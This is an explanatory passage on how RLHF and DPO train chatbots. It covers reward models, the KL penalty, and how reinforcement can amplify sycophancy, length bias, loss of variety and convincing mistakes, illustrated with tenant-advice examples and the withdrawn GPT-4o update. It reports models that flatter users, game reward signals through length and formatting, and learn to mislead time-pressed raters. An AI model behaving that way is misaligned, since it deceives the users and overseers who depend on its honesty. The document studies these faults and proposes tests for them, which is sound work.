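With nine answers to a prompt, each answer appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They solved this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together, which also saved computing time because the model processed each answer only once.

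The final reward model had 6 billion parameters because training was less stable at 175 billion. In a test with separate groups of labelers, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers whose other rankings were in the training data, and 69.6% of choices by labelers whose rankings were not. The labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model could predict a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler could.

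In a later project, *Llama 2*, Meta's annotators chose the better answer and rated how much better it was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". When calculating the loss, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap between the two answers' scores, with a larger margin for clearer preferences. With a margin of 1.0, the loss for the two replies to the tenant would be 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training would keep pushing their scores apart. Meta also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the two can conflict.

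### Reward minus a penalty

In the reinforcement stage, OpenAI adjusted the policy using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO uses another model to predict the reward that a partly written answer will earn. It makes tokens more probable when the resulting reward is higher than predicted, and it limits how much each update can change the policy. InstructGPT's policy generated 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt.

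A policy trained only to raise the score will eventually find answers that the reward model overrates. Stiennon and colleagues measured this by training policies harder and harder against an early reward model. Labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. The usual protection is the KL penalty. With a penalty weight $\beta$, the full reward is

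$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm measures how much more probable the answer has become than it was under the SFT model. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and two possible answers:

| Answer | Reward model's score | Log-ratio | Penalty | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| B | 1.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

The policy is about 400 times more likely than the SFT model to write answer A, but less than three times more likely to write answer B. Answer A scores higher than answer B before the penalty but lower after it.

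The penalty's weight can determine which answer gets the higher full reward. Ouyang and colleagues used a weight of 0.02, which would give answer A a full reward of 1.88 and answer B 1.78. They found that labelers rated answers highest when the weight was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poorly when there was no penalty or the weight was 2.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable.

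### Where the exemplars persist

Exemplars still matter in this stage because training begins with a model that has imitated them, although new answers are not compared with exemplars. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained a separate starting model for two passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in, instead of using the 16-pass model. The final results didn't depend much on these choices. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that starting from a model trained on good demonstrations works significantly better than starting from a base model. It also describes a 70-billion-parameter system whose developers started from a prompted model instead but didn't compare the two approaches.

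The same two-pass model is the anchor, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, in the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a formula for the policy that would result if training maximised the full reward perfectly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its probability from the imitation stage, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

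Suppose the exemplars always open with something to do, so that the SFT model is 1,000 times less likely to give the tenant a version that opens with sympathy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two versions become equally likely once the sympathetic one scores 0.69 higher, which corresponds to labelers choosing it two times in three. With $\beta = 0.02$, InstructGPT's setting, it needs to score only 0.14 higher, which corresponds to labelers choosing it 53% of the time. Even a slight preference among labelers could therefore, in principle, overturn a strong habit learned from the exemplars. Real training usually stops well short of this ideal, so the exemplars probably influence the final model more than the formula suggests.

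The exemplars also set the zero point of the reward. If they average 3.0 on the reward model's original scale, OpenAI's shift subtracts 3.0 from every score, so a 4.2 becomes a 1.2. A score of 1.2 means only roughly that the answer is better than a typical exemplar. The reward model learned from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so a 1.2 on one prompt may not mean the same as a 1.2 on another. Rafailov and colleagues explain that subtracting a baseline based on human answers can make training less erratic, although it doesn't change which policy is best.

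The InstructGPT reward model depended less on the exemplars than the paper's main text implies. The main text describes building it from the SFT model, but an appendix explains that the final version started, mostly for historical reasons, from a GPT-3 model trained on public language tasks, and that starting from the SFT model gave similar results.

### What each stage improved

Labelers compared the models on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. The reinforced model did best, followed by SFT, then GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, and finally GPT-3 alone, the base model. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts for GPT-3, and the one used was chosen by the reward model's scores.

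Among models with 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. They preferred it to the SFT model about 73% of the time, which is the best single measure of what the reinforcement stage added. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) found the same order with Llama models, although sentences also grew longer at each stage.

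InstructGPT also invented information less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time, compared with 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the material in the prompt. InstructGPT was trained with both imitation and reinforcement, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement.

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, shows a clearer difference between the stages. By automatic scoring, GPT-3 gave true answers to 28% of the questions, the SFT model to 52% and InstructGPT to 71%. But only 25%, 27% and 69% of their answers were both true and informative. Imitation had apparently taught the model to avoid falsehoods largely by giving uninformative answers. The researchers acknowledge that the automatic scores exaggerated the gains from reinforcement, so the real gap is probably smaller.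 When people rated the answers, the gains were small but significant.

Reinforcement also damaged some existing skills. These are the scores of the largest models when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | Reinforced | Reinforced with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
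| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the effect of OpenAI's remedy, which was to keep training the policy on the kind of text used in pretraining while it learned from rewards, with eight pretraining examples for every answer it wrote. This undid most of the damage and hardly changed labelers' preferences, but it doubled the training time. A stronger KL penalty was not an adequate substitute. On the smallest model, the scores on SQuAD and DROP didn't fully recover even when OpenAI raised the penalty weight to 100 times its usual value and anchored the policy to GPT-3 itself.

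InstructGPT still had faults. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of questioning the premise. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it said there was no way to predict the outcome. The researchers suspect it hedged partly because they had instructed labelers to reward humility about what is known.

### Whose preferences these were

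A reward model learns the preferences of particular people doing a paid job under particular instructions. Of the 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered an anonymous survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, so their preferences influenced the rankings too. The prompts came from customers, most of whom OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the customer base towards the company's networks.

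The labelers' instructions also changed between training and testing. During training, labelers put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The finished model reflected the earlier priority. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave practical tips.

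Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers. This suggests that the preference was not peculiar to those 40 people, but the new group came from the same two hiring sources, so the result is little evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

Most comparisons had only one labeler because of cost. Reinforcement treats disagreement very differently than imitation does. When three housing advisers in four prefer the letter to the advice service, a model that imitates them well recommends the letter three times in four. A reward model that fits the same advisers' choices scores the letter higher by $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If the SFT model gives the two answers equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ideal policy recommends the letter about 59,000 times for every time it recommends the advice service.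 This consistency is useful when the majority is right, but it means the policy almost never gives the minority's advice.

### Why judging can teach more than writing

Imitation trains the model to reproduce its exemplars, including the mediocre ones. With comparisons, a labeler can reward the best of several answers, even if it is better than anything the labeler could have written. A housing adviser who writes stiffly can still recognise a clear, kind reply to a tenant. If one model answer in twenty is that good, training on comparisons can make such answers usual. Comparing answers is also quicker than writing them, so the same budget usually buys more comparisons than exemplars.

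Stiennon and colleagues' summarization experiments are good evidence for this. Labelers compared each model's summary of a Reddit post with the Reddit poster's own. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter reinforced model 61% of the time, but those of a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries 43% of the time. They preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter reinforced model's summaries still more often, about 65% of the time after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. Labelers gave that model's summaries the top mark for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human summaries and 20% for those of an imitation model of the same size.

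The Reddit users, however, wrote quick summaries of their own posts for free, and these are easier to beat than the work of a paid writer with a guideline and an editor. Stiennon and colleagues also spent thousands of hours of labelers' time on comparisons, and say they couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human summaries for the imitation model. InstructGPT's evidence has the same gap, because the reinforced model benefited from both the exemplars and the rankings. The 73% preference over SFT shows that the extra stage helped, but not that ranking improves a model more than writing exemplars for the same number of hours.

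Models can also be better at choosing than at writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tested this on creative writing with two sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. When a model wrote several drafts and picked one, its choice was on average better than a single draft. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one. Using the model's own judgments as a reward then improved its writing. Because models rather than people judged the writing, the result is weaker evidence about what human readers would like.

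One limit of this argument is that a labeler can choose only among the answers shown. If none of the model's replies asks where the tenant lives, ranking them can't teach it to ask, but one exemplar can show it how.

Answers of similar quality are hard for both annotators and reward models to rank. In Meta's tests, the helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when one answer was significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when the difference was negligible. As a chatbot improves and its answers become more alike, more of the comparisons will probably be close and therefore uninformative.

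People also disagree, although often mildly. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which trained in-house annotators and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs of answers. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs. They chose opposite winners on 4.5%, so in most of the disagreements one group saw a tie.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that ready-made model judges consistently underrated expert human writing relative to fluent model prose, which may be a more serious flaw in automated judging. Training a chatbot on such scores would make its answers less like those of the writers the developer had paid to improve it.

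### Training on comparisons directly

The full procedure involves an SFT model, a reward model, a policy and PPO's model for predicting rewards, and the policy must keep writing new answers throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without most of this, called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They rearranged the formula for the ideal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy:

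$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome part is $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. But it is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the chatbot itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

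At the start of training, the policy and the SFT model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. If training raises the log-ratio to 4 for the letter to the tenant and lowers it to −6 for the 30-day reply, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the gap in implied reward is 1.0, which gives the same 73% prediction as the separate reward model. As with that model, the loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even if both answers become less probable, provided that the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

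Pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order produce the largest updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

DPO keeps the exemplars as its starting point and anchor but needs no zero point. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's chose DPO's 58% of the time. The largest models in these tests had about 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says DPO is much simpler to implement than RLHF and more stable in training.

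DPO also raises the question of why to train a reward model at all. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the policy's own answers add none. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under idealised assumptions, training directly on the comparisons produces the same policy as training a reward model first and then optimising against it.

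Training a model directly on human comparisons and training it through a reward model give different results in practice. Swamy and colleagues tested both methods on summarising Reddit posts, using the same SFT model, comparisons and optimiser. One group of models learned directly from the human comparisons. For the other group, a reward model ranked 25 new answers to each prompt, and the policy learned from the best and worst of them. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second group's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

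Their preferred explanation is a more precise version of the idea that judging is easier than writing. A rule for recognising a good summary may be simpler than a rule for producing one, and so learnable from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that satisfies the simpler rule. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

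Swamy and colleagues also predicted when the advantage would disappear. When they asked for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, the reward model helped by at most about one percentage point. It didn't help at all when they scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a human-written one. A model that can judge by that standard must in effect know the human summary, so it could write that summary itself. These results fit the explanation well, but they all come from short summaries, and a chatbot's answers vary much more.

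### What later developers kept and replaced

Swamy and colleagues observed in early 2025 that developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* still lists SFT on high-quality examples as the first step of RLHF. The companies behind the leading chatbots publish little about their newest training methods, so it is hard to tell how closely they still follow InstructGPT.

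PPO has turned out to be the easiest part to replace. Alternatives include DPO and training the chatbot to imitate the answer that the reward model scores highest. Meta used the second method for the early versions of Llama 2's chatbot, before adding PPO. One version became worse at rhyming after training only on the previous version's answers. Meta got better results by also training on the best answers from all earlier rounds.

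The source of the reward has changed too. The 2026 survey describes developers supplementing human judgments with feedback from AI models, and using automatic checks in maths and programming. *Aligning Autoresearch* attributes much of the recent progress in those subjects to checkable answers, but says that learning from human comparisons is still the basis for training models to follow instructions. No program can check whether a reply to the tenant is tactful, so that part of the reward still has to come from a person or a model standing in for one.

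## How reinforcement distorts tone, structure and content

Suppose a tenant writes to a chatbot, "I gave the keys back a day late, so I think my landlord can keep the whole deposit." One reply politely corrects her, while another agrees and praises her for taking responsibility. If raters choose the second reply even slightly more often, reinforcement can make agreement the chatbot's usual answer. Other small biases can make its answers longer, its mistakes more convincing and its wording less varied.

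### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It includes endorsing a false belief, dropping a correct answer when the user objects, and giving undeserved praise. Raters may reward it because agreement feels kinder, or because they share the user's mistake.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how optimisation enlarges this bias. They start from the same ideal policy as Rafailov and colleagues, which multiplies each answer's probability under the SFT model by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Let $p$ be the share of the SFT model's answers that agree with a user's false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ for those answers, and $m_0$ the average for answers that correct the user. After reinforcement, the share that agrees is

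$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

which is higher than $p$ whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose the SFT model agrees with the tenant 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.1 more than every correction. With that gap, raters choose agreement in only 52.5% of comparisons. With $\beta = 0.05$, the ratio of $m_1$ to $m_0$ is $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the ideal policy agrees 65% of the time. If the SFT model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward would have raised that to 7%. Exemplars that firmly teach the model to correct people therefore give some protection against this shift towards agreement.

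Reinforcement learning can make a chatbot agree with users more often even when agreeing answers score lower on average than corrections. Suppose corrections score zero, and nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time. The tenth is so grovelling that it wins only 1% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices scores the two kinds of agreement at 0.41 and −4.60, an average of about −0.09. But at $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal policy would agree 93% of the time, up from 20%, because it would drop the grovelling answers and favour the other agreeing ones. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the effect of strong optimisation depends on the highest-scoring answers, not the average ones.

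They also tested public reward models on factual questions that included either a user's mistaken guess or a user's objection to a correct answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers didn't control for length or warmth, which the instructions may also have changed, so some of the gap may not be due to agreement.

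More convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which an SFT model wrote several answers to each prompt and the researchers kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. Training the SFT model with PPO also made it more sycophantic.

A developer can test for sycophancy by asking each question three times: with no guess from the user, with a wrong guess, and with a right one. A sycophantic model's accuracy falls after the wrong guess. The right guess helps detect a model that always contradicts the user, which would otherwise do well on the test.

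### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because a user with a misconception will give a low rating to an answer that corrects it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect ratings this way. In spring 2025, OpenAI added those ratings to the reward for GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model.

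OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and chooses how much weight each gets. The April update combined a new reward signal with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

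Adding user ratings to the reward can make training favour flattery, even when the primary signal has most of the weight. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than a flattering reply, while user ratings score it 0.5 lower. With the primary signal alone, training favours the correction. If the developer gives the primary signal 60% of the weight and user ratings 40%, the correction's lead becomes $0.6 \times 0.3 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = -0.02$, so training favours the flattering reply.

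OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The usual tests had looked good. OpenAI hadn't required a test for sycophancy before release or asked its expert testers to look for it. Some of the testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. The company gave that result more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

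The trial was not an independent check, because it used much the same evidence as the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them. In its first note on the withdrawal, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a launch, even when the metrics are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI had already promised changes to training and to the model's system prompt in its first note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

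User ratings are a likely cause, but OpenAI published no measurements that separate their effect from that of the other changes. To do that, it would have had to train the same update without the ratings and compare the two models.

### Project Lily

Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily judge conversations they took no part in. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes internal documents about contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop anthropomorphising itself (presenting itself as human). A reply that tells a tenant "I remember how stressful my first flat was" has both faults.

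Reading whole conversations helps raters notice sycophancy, because it can build up gradually. Each reply to an angry tenant may look reasonable, even if by the tenth the chatbot endorses a plan it would have discouraged in the first. An outside rater also has less reason than the tenant to enjoy the agreement. But the rater knows only the tenant's side of the dispute, and can't tell whether the landlord is as bad as the tenant thinks.

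Having contractors review conversations reduces users' privacy. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

The instructions for such work can affect a great many ratings. According to another document that Cox obtained, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. If a rule requires all of them to mark down any expression of sympathy, the chatbot may become cold towards people who need sympathy.

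### Longer answers, lists and headings

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so raters have good reason to prefer many of them. But a reward model can learn to reward length itself, and the policy can then raise its score by repeating advice, adding warnings or explaining things the tenant already knows. Headings and bullet points can also raise the score, because they look thorough to a rater in a hurry.

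Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, compared answers of similar length before and after reinforcement. They found that most of the increase in reward came from writing longer answers, not from writing better answers of the same length. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they still got most of the measured improvement over SFT, so that improvement is weak evidence of better advice.

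Automated judges share this bias toward longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) examines a test in which a model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. When that same GPT-4 model was the chatbot being tested, its win rate was 22.9% if asked to be concise and 64.3% if asked to be verbose. After a statistical adjustment for length, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. Some of the remaining gap may be fair, since a very short answer can leave out something important.

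A reward model can learn a strong preference for a format from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) produced such a preference with examples favouring that format that made up less than 1% of the training data.

A developer can test for this by changing only the layout of an answer. For example, they can write the advice to the tenant as a plain paragraph, then put the same sentences under headings and bullets. If the reward model consistently scores the second version higher, even for questions that need no list, it is rewarding layout. To test for length, the developer can add a sentence that repeats the first one and check whether the score rises. After reinforcement, it is also worth repeating the length check used on the SFT model and counting the answers that use lists.

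### More convincing mistakes

Reinforcement can also make false claims harder to spot. Raters who can't check a legal deadline may still reward an answer that sounds confident, explains its reasoning and refers to a statute. The policy then learns to include these signs of reliability whether or not the deadline is right. SFT can also teach a model to make things up, but in reinforcement learning raters reward the fabrications that fool them.

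In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, then compared those judgments with the known answers. Reinforcement made the model better at convincing people that its answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and 18 points for programming problems.

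The time limit made mistakes easier to miss, but paid raters have deadlines too. Developers can adapt the experiment into a test by mixing questions with known answers into the rating work and tracking how often raters approve a wrong answer from each version of the model. If approval rises while accuracy stays flat, the ratings have stopped measuring what the developer wants. Asking raters whether they feel confident won't reveal this.

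### Less variety

Imitation can preserve several ways of answering, but reinforcement favours whichever scores highest. Suppose the SFT model has ten equally likely openings for its reply to the tenant, and one scores just 0.1 higher than the others. The ideal policy uses that opening 23% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.02$, the share rises to 94%, so users will rarely see the other nine, though they may also be good.

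Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared the two stages in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They sampled many answers to each prompt and measured how much the wording and meaning varied. The reinforced models performed better on unfamiliar prompts than the SFT models did, but their answers were significantly less varied. This loss of variety may therefore be acceptable for legal advice, but it is a serious fault when someone asks for ten story ideas.

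A developer can repeat the test by sampling 16 answers to each prompt from each checkpoint, with the same randomness setting. The average similarity between pairs of answers to the same prompt shows how varied they are. Measuring similarity across different prompts also helps, because a chatbot may give every user a slightly different answer but open each one with the same compliment.

### Finding the stage responsible

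A fault in the finished chatbot may have been there before reinforcement began. To check, the developer should give the SFT and reinforced checkpoints the same prompts, with the same chat template and settings, and count how often each shows the fault. The developer should then count how often the fault appears in the exemplars, and compare how often it appears in the preferred and rejected answers in the comparison data.

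Here are three invented results for answers that open with sympathy:

| Exemplars | SFT model | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Reinforced model | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 50% | 50% | 61% | Exemplars |
| 10% | 12% | 35% | 25% | 45% | Comparisons |
| 10% | 12% | 25% | 25% | 45% | Reinforcement, by a route that counting doesn't show |

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy in three small open models, using three tests. The preference stage used DPO or a close variant instead of a separate reward model. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then had a further reinforcement stage, with rewards based on checks a program could run.

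| Test and model | Base | SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a right answer: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Drops a right answer: OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Drops a right answer: Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Shares the user's opinion: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Shares the user's opinion: OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
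| Shares the user's opinion: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image: SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image: OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Protects the user's self-image: Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the last three rows, the scores jumped during SFT, when the models learned to give advice like a chatbot. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, and it came from the stage with checkable rewards, where no rater was choosing the more agreeable answer.

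Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that differed between sycophantic and other answers, and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT. Many of their examples involved personas or cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the measurement may partly reflect cheerfulness. SFT also trained the models on 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training did.

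This doesn't entirely rule out reinforcement as a cause. Many of the SFT answers came from other chatbots that had been through preference training. A developer who trains on those answers may be teaching its model the preferences of someone else's raters.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B. The researchers asked it 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then objected in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

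A developer who inspected the comparisons would probably have approved them. Only 4% involved more than one turn, and the preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

The difference lay in which models had written the answers. For about half of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one wrote the rejected answer. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. DPO apparently taught OLMo to become more like the large model and less like the tiny one, including in ways that no single pair revealed. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo on those pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the preferred and rejected labels, it gave in 0.6% of the time.

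When training was repeated with 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy explained about three-quarters of the variation in the results. Filtering out the 60,000 most suspicious training pairs had little effect, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes only a slight improvement after another method removed 30,000. An experiment that changes the training, such as swapping the labels, can therefore reveal a cause that reading the data would not.

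Yang and colleagues found that the same model dropped right answers only 3.3 points more often after the same stage. They used maths and medical questions and increasingly elaborate rebuttals, whereas Blank and colleagues used short objections. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why such results vary. It compared 13 checkpoints and found that base models already deferred to a claim in the prompt, but mostly kept their answer when a user objected without giving a reason. Every model with further training gave in to such objections more often than its base model did.

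Yao and colleagues also distinguish how much a user's suggestion sways a model from how strongly the model favored its original answer. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1.0 on a log-odds scale and the user's wrong guess shifts the balance by 1.5, so the model changes its answer. If further training raises the lead to 2.0 while the guess has the same effect, the model keeps its answer and looks less sycophantic, though it gives the guess just as much weight. A developer who counts only changed answers can't tell whether training made the model less deferential or strengthened its preference for the original answer.

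Some models also change their answers without any pressure. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave models a verdict on a moral question, then either an objection or a neutral remark. After the first part of its pretraining, OLMo 3 7B reversed the verdict 46% of the time in response to the neutral remark. A test needs such a control message, or it will count ordinary instability as sycophancy.

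Across 741 checkpoints from 30 model series, Huang and Cai found that sycophancy usually appeared before SFT. Later training could raise or lower the average, and it largely determined which questions a model gave in on. Tülu 3 70B's own preference-stage checkpoint identified with 90% precision the questions where the finished model was weakest, compared with 50% for a different model trained from the same base. Developers should therefore use their own checkpoints to find these questions, rather than a list from a related model.

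### Remedies and what they cost

**Length-controlled scoring** subtracts the part of the reward that comes from length. If repeating old advice raises the score by 0.2 for every 100 words, the developer can deduct 0.2 per 100 words. This is easy to implement, but it penalises necessary words too. A tenant who asks for a complete letter needs more than three sentences, so the deduction should depend on the task. Training may also reinforce another shortcut, such as bold headings, and the developer will have to test for that.

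The equivalent for sycophancy is a penalty for agreeing with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops reinforcement from increasing such agreement:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the first tenant example the penalty is 0.1, equal to the advantage that agreement had, and it returns the share of agreeing answers to 20%. It can't reduce the share below the SFT model's level. It needs a detector that can identify both agreement and user errors, and the policy may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the penalty, so how much it would harm other abilities, if at all, is unknown.

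**A stronger KL penalty** is easier to apply. Raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.1 in the same example reduces the share of agreeing answers from 65% to 40%, and a $\beta$ of 0.5 reduces it to 23%. But a stronger penalty also weakens everything useful that the policy would have learned from the reward, and it keeps the policy closer to the SFT model, including any sycophancy in that model. It may not restore variety either. When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty, the model performed worse and its answers to each prompt became less varied.

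**Mixing exemplar training back in** means continuing to imitate exemplars during reinforcement. This can preserve a plain opening or a habit of asking where the tenant lives, even when the reward doesn't favour either. It takes extra computing time, and it can make the model's answers worse if they are already better than the exemplars. The developer should first check the exemplars for the fault, because in Yang and colleagues' models, more of the same SFT data could easily have increased sycophancy.

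Revising the instructions given to raters addresses the problem closer to its source. The developer could tell raters to check the facts before considering tone, and to choose the shorter of two equally useful answers. Old comparisons will still reflect the old instructions, so the developer has to discard them, pay people to judge them again, or accept a mixture of old and new judgments. InstructGPT's excessive hedging suggests that raters can also overcorrect.

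Better instructions wouldn't have fixed OLMo 3's sycophancy, because its comparisons already favoured answers that rejected false premises. Blank and colleagues suggest taking the preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, or from a wide mixture of models. Tülu 3's developers had used a mixture, and the model's sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with pairs from the large and tiny Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

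## Rewarding similarity to the human-written answer

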